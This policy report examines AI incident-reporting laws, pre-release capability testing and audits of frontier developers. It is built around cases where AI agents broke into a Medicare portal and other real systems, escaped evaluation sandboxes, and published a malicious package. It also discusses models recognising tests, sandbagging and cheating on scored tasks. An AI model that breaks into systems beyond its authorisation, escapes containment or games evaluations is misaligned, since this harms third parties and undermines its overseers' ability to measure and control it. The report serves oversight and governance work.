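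On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. The agent, which ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried to reach non-public data at a national health institute and failed. It then turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it made the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or credentials.

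OpenAI did not notice the Medicare portal breach at the time. After the Hugging Face breach, its security team reviewed billions of past agent runs, and it had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after it knew and, by the count in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), 84 days after the break-in. OpenAI later said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

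SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. No one accessed the model weights, and the harm was far below 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI arguably lost control of the agent, but no one was injured. The fourth category comes closest because the agent did something OpenAI did not want, but it requires the agent to deceive its developer, and the published account describes no such deception. If the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days of discovering it, which means by 27 August at the latest.

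New York's law would not have required a report either, even if it had been in force. Article 73 doesn't apply, because an internal research agent is not a high-risk system on the European market. It is less clear whether the code of practice required a report. OpenAI has signed it, and an agent that breaks into a government server looks like a cybersecurity breach related to the model. But the breach has to be serious, and Services Australia rated the impact "low". It is also doubtful whether European rules apply to harm done entirely in Australia.

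The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report of the breach, but this depends on the meaning of "loss of control". The breach qualifies if the term covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's server without its developer noticing for eight weeks. It doesn't qualify if people must have tried and failed to stop the model, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to stop it. The summary doesn't define the term, so a regulator or a court would have to.

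| Rule | Was a report due? | Last day, counting from 12 August | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | 27 August, had the breach qualified | Cal OES |
| RAISE Act | No, and not yet in force | 15 August, had it qualified | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Article 73 | No | 27 August, had it qualified | A national regulator in the EU |
| EU code of practice | Arguable | 17 August | The EU's AI Office |
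| FRONTIER Act | Probably, had it been law | Not stated | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

No recipient in the table is Australian. SB 53 lists the bodies to which California may forward a report, and the list includes no foreign governments, so the Australian government would have had to rely on the US government to tell it about the incident. The duty OpenAI proposed in September, to warn the victim promptly in writing, fits this case best.

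An earlier warning would have been useful because the server still had the flaw. Services Australia took the portal offline on the evening of 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had documented the problem. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected vulnerability within about 10 hours, down from about two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. By that estimate, even a 72-hour deadline for warning a victim about an unfixed flaw is slow.

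Some of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read it. Five days after the email arrived, the agency confirmed the flaw and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard on day nine. Nobody at the agency had thought to call the institute until a ministerial adviser texted to ask whether anyone had, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

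Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November. The third is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and break-ins by agents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The review created no reporting duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Albanese said national AI standards due by the end of the year would set out how companies must notify the government, but not how quickly. Dedicated legislation is planned for 2027.

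### Harm, near misses and an unfinished cyber rule

The Medicare case is what safety specialists call a near miss, an event that did little damage but could have done a great deal. Sidhu and colleagues found that regulators and researchers disagree about whether to count near misses as incidents. The EU's definition requires actual harm, as does that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported failures, includes events that nearly caused harm. California falls in between because its deception category can apply before anyone is hurt.

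SB 53 defines a critical safety incident differently for whistleblower protection than for incident reporting. Only the whistleblower definition includes a theft of model weights that damages property but injures no one.

Older high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The argument for creating one is that near misses are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses with less harm. However, a company that runs billions of agent sessions will find many in which an agent tried to access something it shouldn't have, and a rule that required reporting every attempt would make the few important ones hard to find. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

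Testing is another disputed boundary. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* puts part of the gap down to an exclusion for the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents reached Hugging Face. The statutory exclusion is narrower than that. It belongs only to the deception category, and only covers tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing hacking ability. What kept the breach out of the other categories was that nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. A broader exclusion would be a mistake in any new law, because both of the 2026 OpenAI breaches came to light as events in testing or training. (The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does exclude structured testing.)

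How to count incidents is also unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Because each violation carries a fine, the answer could greatly change the total fine for an event like the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents.

Congress faced a similar dispute over ordinary hacking. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 set reporting deadlines of 72 hours for a serious cyber incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment, but left CISA to define which incidents and companies the act covers. CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Industry groups objected that the draft was far too broad. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for a final rule, and the definitions were still unsettled in 2026. The act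 does not require anyone to report until a final rule takes effect.

Officials had decades of experience with hacking when they started writing that rule. They have perhaps three years of experience with AI agents, so an agency told to define "AI incident" from scratch after a disaster would probably take at least as long as that rule took. SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it because the legislature wrote the definition into the law. This was faster, but the definition missed the first two serious cases.

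### What governments have received so far

Almost no reports made under these laws are publicly known. SB 53 had been in force for seven months when a committee of the California legislature held a hearing on the Hugging Face breach on 10 August. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES's first yearly summary can't show whether companies are complying. If it lists no incidents, that could mean that none happened, that the definition excluded those that did, or that a company failed to report one.

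Officials learned most of what they know in other ways. Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced incidents voluntarily, and Reuters uncovered one from May in which AI agents hijacked a German website. Companies that have disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have looked for them.

Before SB 53 took effect, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI wanted a stronger law, but nothing in the statute's text contradicts its argument, and an inspector has no means of finding incidents that go unreported.

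### Does a report prevent anything?

Critics of reporting laws, including the columnist in The Progressive who wrote about California, say that reports come too late to prevent the damage. The Medicare breach supports a stronger criticism. Every deadline in the table runs from when the company discovers the incident, and OpenAI took 55 days to discover this one, so even a one-hour deadline would have changed nothing in June. If OpenAI had been monitoring its agents closely enough to notice the breach immediately, and had been required to report it, a government would have learned, about three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's servers.

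A law that requires companies to report incidents therefore also needs to require them to monitor for incidents. OpenAI came to support a monitoring requirement in August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked the state to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both fit that wording well. However, monitoring will never catch every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in commercial AI cloud services, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of the incidents.

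Defenders of incident reporting mostly accept that it directly prevents little harm, but value it for the evidence it provides. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes a dilemma in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but leave people exposed if they wait. Reports are supposed to ease this by showing what goes wrong and how often. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly describes the law as a test bed that collects information for later regulation.

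Events in 2026 give some support to the idea that disclosing incidents helps later rule-making. The Hugging Face disclosure led OpenAI to search its records, where it found the Medicare breach, and that breach led an Australian government to promise a regulator. But no reporting law prompted the Hugging Face disclosure, and California's confidentiality rules would have hidden it from everyone outside a few offices. Evidence helps later rule-making only if the people writing the rules can see enough detail to tell a stolen password from a model that escaped its test. A yearly anonymous summary covering a handful of companies probably won't provide that.

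Several laws and proposals address the objection by attaching duties or enforcement powers to reporting. Under Article 73, the company must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and the regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified. The 2022 US cyber act lets CISA subpoena a company that it believes has failed to report. The FRONTIER Act would link reports to an official who could suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which the Medicare breach did not pose. Australia plans a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose significant penalties, and is considering making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI system from breaking the law. Companies that report in time would get some protection from penalties. Without it, a company's lawyers may find it safest not to look for incidents.

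Of these, a power to investigate may be the most useful, because an official with a subpoena would not have to agree to limits on what to examine. METR and Redwood, which had access to OpenAI only with the company's permission, agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, according to Mission Local.

### How ready reporting is

Legislators can define the reporting duty now if they list events rather than levels of harm. The list could include a model entering a computer system outside its developer's control without the owner's permission, or someone copying the model weights without authorisation. An engineer can check log files for either event in an afternoon. Such a list would produce some trivial reports and miss events that nobody had anticipated. But it would be easier to apply than a standard such as "materially increased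 catastrophic risk", which requires a company to make a damaging judgement about itself.

Compliance is the weak point, for the reason ARI gave. Requiring developers to keep logs and letting the government inspect them would help. Requiring developers to notify victims directly would also help, because a victim can check the developer's claims against its own servers, as Services Australia did.

A government needs fewer specialists to receive incident reports than to test frontier models, but it still needs some, and the companies that develop those models also want to hire them. Three people who worked on the Carnegie report have since joined Cal OES, Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. The Australian emails suggest that the cheapest improvement is an address that staff monitor and developers already know about, with a list of whom to call next.

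Reporting would have helped moderately in the Medicare case, mainly by getting the hole closed weeks earlier, and hardly at all in the first hours of the Hugging Face attack. A reporting requirement could take effect quickly, as California's law became enforceable three months after it was signed. After an incident, another state or country could copy the text with a better list of events to report and move just as fast, without waiting for an agency to write a rule.

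SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in 2026, so any change to it has to start with the legislature.

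## Testing models for dangerous capabilities before release

Testing a model before release is meant to find dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network or help make a biological weapon. Developers already run these tests on their own models, and government bodies in Britain and the United States also run them with the developers' agreement. Legislators could require these tests fairly quickly. Deciding which result should stop a release is much harder, because nobody can yet name a score that shows a model is safe.

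### From a threat to a score

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network. It is a cyber range, a set of computers on which people or models can practise attacks without harming anyone.

Testers start with a threat, such as an intruder taking over a company's entire network. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve AI companies. The threats these policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some also cover other threats, such as a model copying itself onto new servers.

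Next, testers need a task that stands in for the threat. AISI divided its simulated network takeover into 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The simulation has no active defenders, and an agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether a model that succeeds there would also succeed against a well-defended company. Tests for biological weapons are even less realistic, because nobody can rehearse an attack with a real pathogen. Testers instead compare a model's answers with those of experts, or measure how much better novices do with the model's help than without it.

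The testers then try to get the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses to help, lacks a basic tool or reaches its usage limit will look harmless. AISI found that raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) improved results on its ranges by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could get the same improvement by paying for more tokens, without any extra skill. Only seven of the twelve policies that METR compared included a commitment to avoid underestimating the model during testing.

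In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the test, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

The last part is a threshold, meaning a result that triggers some action, such as stronger safeguards or a halt. The Last Ones doesn't have one, so AISI publishes the score and others decide what to do about it. Nine of the twelve company policies contain thresholds, but most are descriptions rather than numbers. OpenAI's policy, for example, puts a model in its "High" category for biology if it gives novices "meaningful" help with a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test score translates directly into "meaningful", so someone has to make that judgement, and under a company policy that person usually works for the company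 that wants to release the model.

### Testing duties already in force, and one voluntary offer

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that developers who sign the Act's code of practice must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier beyond what their models can do today. They must also estimate when they might pass their highest tier, and run lighter tests at preset points, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

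The developer chooses the tiers. The EU has therefore made testing compulsory without setting a common pass mark.

California's SB 53 requires less. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds. It must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. The law lets the company choose its tests. New York's RAISE Act will require a similar framework.

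China requires providers of public-facing generative AI to pass a security assessment before launch, though the assessment mostly concerns content such as politically sensitive or discriminatory output. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China add evaluations for catastrophic risks. They mention reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability. DeepSeek did not publish the results, so nobody outside the company can use them.

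Most other governments have less experience with testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a review of 24 countries led by a Beijing research institute, finds that most are better prepared institutionally than they are to do technical evaluations or check compliance. It recommends testing models before deployment, against thresholds set in advance, for capabilities that could cause widespread harm that is hard to reverse.

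In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to create a voluntary testing framework under which developers can give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that the framework does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk.

It soon became less clear whether the review was voluntary. OpenAI had planned an open launch for its model GPT-5.6, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes the company's announcement that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In August ARI (2026) claimed that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". MLex's *US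 Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026) covers a letter sent that month, a few days after a deadline for putting the voluntary review into practice, in which the senators asked the White House to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials have held a model back, and ARI has an interest in showing that the current system is arbitrary. But GPT-5.6 is a clear case of a company delaying a release because the government asked, with no statute setting out what the company had to prove. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that legislation should replace government action that rests on questionable legal authority and gives companies no due process. A release-approval law could limit the power that officials already had in this case, though opponents usually warn that such a law would give officials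 too much power over companies.

### The bills that would make testing compulsory

Congress had a bill of this kind well before the Hugging Face breach. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have required developers above a computing threshold to submit models to the Energy Department before release or face daily fines.

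The newer proposals differ on what the government could do if a model tests badly. On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, access to a model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Senator Mark Warner's less strict Secure AI Act would give the NSA access for at least 21 days. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would not require government approval or any fixes.

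| Measure | Who tests | What the developer must wait for | What a bad result can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 (in force, voluntary) | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nothing under the order itself |
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | The NSA | 21 days to pass | Nothing under the bill |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | A review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
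| MONITOR Act | Private verification organizations | Government approval | The government refuses approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests against government safety standards, before internal use as well as release | The Commerce Secretary blocks release |

The American AI Security Act would also let a developer release a model if the government did not finish its review on time. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it makes the law's strength depend on the agency's staffing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found the same weakness in a proposal that OpenAI published in June. The proposal would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could release the model after a deadline even if the evaluation was unfinished. Khan writes that this requirement "binds in proportion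 to CAISI's capacity".

The MONITOR Act would bar a model from sale until the government approved it, so an understaffed regulator would delay releases rather than let them through. Safe models would be delayed along with dangerous ones, and if the delays grew long enough, Congress would probably come under heavy pressure to exempt some models. The regulator would need testers whether the law blocked or allowed releases by default.

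The MONITOR Act relies on private auditors, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models directly, though probably not until its 18-month delay had run out. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Khan argues that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch.

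Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally. Only such a rule would have covered the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The American AI Security Act would tie testing to release, or to deployment after a "substantial modification". Developers update their models often, so the Commerce Department would also need to define which updates count as substantial.

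### Why a reassuring score proves little

A test's result can depend heavily on how it is scored. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol sometimes cheated, getting credit for a task without doing the work. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, its estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR warned that the figures were not robust.

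If a law had barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would have passed under one scoring rule and failed under the other two. The rule that produces the lowest figure gives no credit for cheating, so a model that cheats often can look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Regulators could pick one rule, but specialists disagree about which to use, and the choice changes the figure by a factor of more than 20.

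Testers are also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR said in May that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite contained too few long tasks. Once the best models finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones on nearly every attempt, the range will no longer show which of them is better at hacking. AISI can build harder ranges, but each takes skilled people months to design and check, and a law that named a particular test could still require it years after it stopped being useful.

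A third problem is that models can often recognise a test. Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being evaluated in about 29 percent of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, usually without saying so. Two months earlier, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, had declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. The model said it might be in a test so often that Apollo expected to learn little without a lot of further work.

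Evaluation awareness affects some tests more than others. If the question is whether a model behaves well, good behaviour in a test that the model has recognised says little about how it will behave elsewhere. If the question is whether a model can hack a network, awareness matters only if the model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A model can't fake success on The Last Ones in the same way, provided the testers check how it got there. (Cheating is the exception, and transcripts can usually reveal it.)

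A high score on a dangerous-capability test is much better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. A model that takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts has shown that it can. A model that fails all ten may lack the ability, or it may have had too small a budget, had the wrong tools or failed deliberately. A government could therefore reasonably act on a high score, but it would have much weaker grounds for certifying a model as safe because of a low one.

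The tests are weakest for the risks that legislators may worry about most after an accident. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's proposal would have had CAISI develop these methods later, together with the companies being tested. The same proposal relied on the term "severe risk" in its rules on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability but did not define it. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that as models become more powerful, it is getting harder to oversee them and to understand why they do what they do.

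### When the test does the damage

Other tests besides the one behind the Hugging Face attack have also harmed outsiders. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The cases went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software, and that the package ran on 15 systems. Models from Meta and Google also broke into real systems during a contractor's tests.

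These were tests of the kind that the bills would require. In a hacking evaluation, testers give a capable model attack tools, a large budget and an instruction to break in, often with its usual safeguards switched off. Good elicitation involves all of this, but it also makes an accident worse if the test's containment has a gap, such as a working route to the internet or a target address that belongs to a real company. Every bill that adds a new tester also adds more of these tests, run by organizations that may have less experience containing them than the developer does.

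A duty to test therefore needs a standard for testing safely, and much of that standard could be ordinary engineering. Before the run, someone other than the person who built the test environment would check that it has no route to the outside. During the run, the tester would monitor the agents as closely as a company monitors its public products. OpenAI concluded that this level of monitoring would have caught its own agents. A named person would have the authority and the means to stop the run. The tester would keep full logs and promptly tell any outside victim. An inspector can check each of these measures far more easily than work out what a test score means.

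A law that covers only frontier developers might not apply to an outside testing firm like the contractor, which may not train any models. Legislators could make developers responsible for every test of their unreleased models, including tests run by others, or make whoever runs a test responsible for it. The second option would also cover government testers, whose test environments could have the same gaps.

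Federal proposals have only begun to address this. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October, reported by MeriTalk, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The risks it lists include agents that escape from secure testing environments. A containment standard could be one of the quicker ones to write, since banks, laboratories and security firms have long isolated dangerous software. But agents that look for flaws in the isolation itself are a newer problem, and OpenAI's agents found such flaws in July.

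### Requiring the test without a pass mark

Legislators could require developers to test models for named threats, give the government access before release, and publish the results, without also setting a pass mark. A pass mark is a score that entitles the developer to release the model because the government accepts that it is safe. The bills tend to combine the two, but only the testing duties are ready enough to require now.

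OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers already work with CAISI on pre-release evaluations. Khan considers public reporting the item in that proposal that is most ready to implement, because Congress could copy the format from the companies' own reports, SB 53 and the EU code. She adds that a statute would need to specify which fields the report must contain, how often and where the company must file it, and who decides when a company has redacted too much. The regulator would also need a complete, confidential copy. Otherwise, a developer could remove an alarming result as a "trade secret" and nobody outside the company would know.

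A duty to test without a pass mark has a serious weakness if it stands alone, because a company could find that its model is very good at hacking, publish the result and release the model the next day. This is one reason the stronger bills include a power to block a release. A government can use that power without a pass mark. Officials would look at the evidence on a particular model, give reasons for stopping its release and defend those reasons in court. A developer whose model scored low would not receive a certificate, so it would remain responsible if the model later did harm. Khan sees this kind of liability as what would give the other duties consequences, though she notes that OpenAI stated it only as a principle.

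Others worry that companies will choose easy tests. A statute could limit this by naming the threats to test for, requiring a realistic budget and making developers keep the transcripts, so that a government tester could rerun a sample. Small differences in method would still affect the results, as METR's three figures for Sol show. But publishing how a score was produced lets outsiders argue about the method, which they can't do with an unexplained pass. After several years of reports, regulators might have enough comparable results to set thresholds for a few well-understood abilities, probably hacking first.

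Publishing a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. Government testers could see the full record, while the public report gave the score, the budget and the conditions. Cost is a smaller concern at present, though Khan calls testing duties a tollbooth for any start-up trying to reach the frontier. Who pays will depend on which developers the law covers.

| Readiness question | Duty to test, give access and publish | Pass mark that certifies safety |
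|---|---|---|
| Can the duty be defined? | Yes, if the statute names the threats, the access period and the contents of the report | Not yet; specialists disagree on scoring, and some risks have no agreed test |
| Can compliance be checked? | Mostly; officials know when they got access and can rerun a sample of tests | Officials can check the score but not whether it means the model is safe |
| Are there people to check it? | A few, at CAISI, the NSA and AISI; more than one or two simultaneous reviews could strain them | The same few, with far more at stake in each decision |
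| Would it have mattered in the incident? | Little at Hugging Face unless it covered internal models and safe testing; more if a criminal misused a public model | Little at Hugging Face; elsewhere it might have given false comfort |
| How soon could it bind? | Within months, if the statute sets the terms itself | Years |
| Can it be revised? | Yes, if the agency can update the list of threats and methods | With difficulty, because companies would have planned releases around the number |

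Money could ease the staffing constraint sooner than the others. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI's summary. The money would help most if it came before an accident, because hiring staff and getting them security clearances takes time.

Warner's bill writes the 21 days into the statute, while the American AI Security Act would leave the details to Commerce Department regulations, which would take longer. Any bill would also need President Trump's signature, and his June order specifically ruled out licensing. A short, fixed period of government access may have a better chance than the MONITOR Act's approval rule because it is closer to what that order already offers.

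## Independent audits of AI developers

Unlike a capability test, which examines a model, an audit examines the company that built it. An auditor checks whether a developer follows its stated practices, and sometimes whether those practices are good enough. Auditors look for problems that a model's score on a hacking test would not reveal, such as OpenAI monitoring its internal tests less closely than its public products before the Hugging Face breach.

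Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits that six companies promised under the White House accord are voluntary.

### How an audit works, and what the auditor can see

An audit begins with criteria, the written requirements the auditor will judge the company against. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor every AI agent running inside the company. The auditor would ask for a list of all agent runs over three months, choose 200 and ask engineers for the monitoring record of each. If eight records are missing, the auditor has to find out whether someone made a mistake or a whole team had switched monitoring off. The company can then correct factual errors in the findings, the auditor writes a report, and a later audit checks whether the company fixed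 the problem.

If the company makes the list and leaves out its test environments, the 200 runs could all look fine. An auditor therefore needs enough access to check that the list is complete.

| Access | What the auditor can check | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the company published what the law requires | California's SB 53, where any reader can do this |
| Unredacted documents | Whether internal papers match the public claims | Illinois's SB 315 |
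| Staff, records and systems | Whether people follow the written procedures | The FRONTIER Act |
| A desk inside the company | What changes from week to week | Anthropic's September offer to outside evaluators |

Examining a model's internal computations is a further step, and a much less mature one.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters most for auditors. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Chiodo said an auditor given a million documents gets as little done as one given nothing. Illinois promises auditors "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit but does not mention interviews.

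Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance. In a limited-assurance engagement, the auditor reports finding nothing to suggest that a claim is wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level for a listed company's annual accounts, takes enough work to support an opinion that the claim is right. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit led by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed a four-level scale for AI audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The institute recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Illinois's law does not specify a level, so audits that satisfy it could differ greatly in depth.

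### Illinois: an audit of the company's own promises

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Audit requirements had failed in New York and California. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that New York's legislators removed a third-party audit requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

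The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every year they must also hire an outside auditor to check whether they have complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

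The auditor describes any material departures from the rules, assesses the company's internal controls and explains the methods used. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, but the audit provision gives them no right to the full report.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The same penalties apply to a developer that breaks its own framework, so an auditor's finding could lead to a lawsuit. However, the developer writes the framework and can weaken a promise it has failed to keep, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

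The Illinois law requires AI developers to have a framework and to hire an auditor starting on the same day, 1 January 2028. Auditors will have no past compliance with the law to examine on that day, and the law sets no date for finishing the first audit, so the public might not see a report until 2029.

### The FRONTIER Act: a licensed judge of adequacy

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would require a yearly compliance audit, in wording close to Illinois's. Separately, it would require ongoing assessment of the very largest developers by a licensed independent verification organization. The sponsors' June draft was broader and would have required verifiers for all large frontier developers within a year of becoming law, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

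| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI |
| Question | Does the developer follow the law's rules, including its own framework? | Does it follow its own framework? | Are its framework and safeguards adequate? |
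| How often | Yearly | Yearly | A report at least every six months |
| What the government gets | Redacted report | Full copy, to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Full report, and supporting papers on request |
| Start | 1 January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for a verifier with spare capacity |

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary could revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete, or if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately controlled.

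The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the company to negotiate the findings first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more to give a signed opinion on whether that response is enough. The verifier would also have seven days to report anything it later learned that invalidated its conclusions. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment. These duties would also cover models used only inside the company, as in the Hugging Face attack.

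The standard the verifier has to apply is much weaker than this procedure. A developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. There is no agreed way to estimate the chance that a model will help kill more than 50 people, so two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same records. A verifier who believed a company's forecast of enormous benefits from a product used by hundreds of millions of people might also accept a considerable risk.

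Illinois's law would still matter if the bill passed. Illinois lets developers meet its requirements by complying with an equivalent federal law that the state's emergency agency has designated. The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new obligations on third-party auditing, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

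### California: rules for auditors without a required audit

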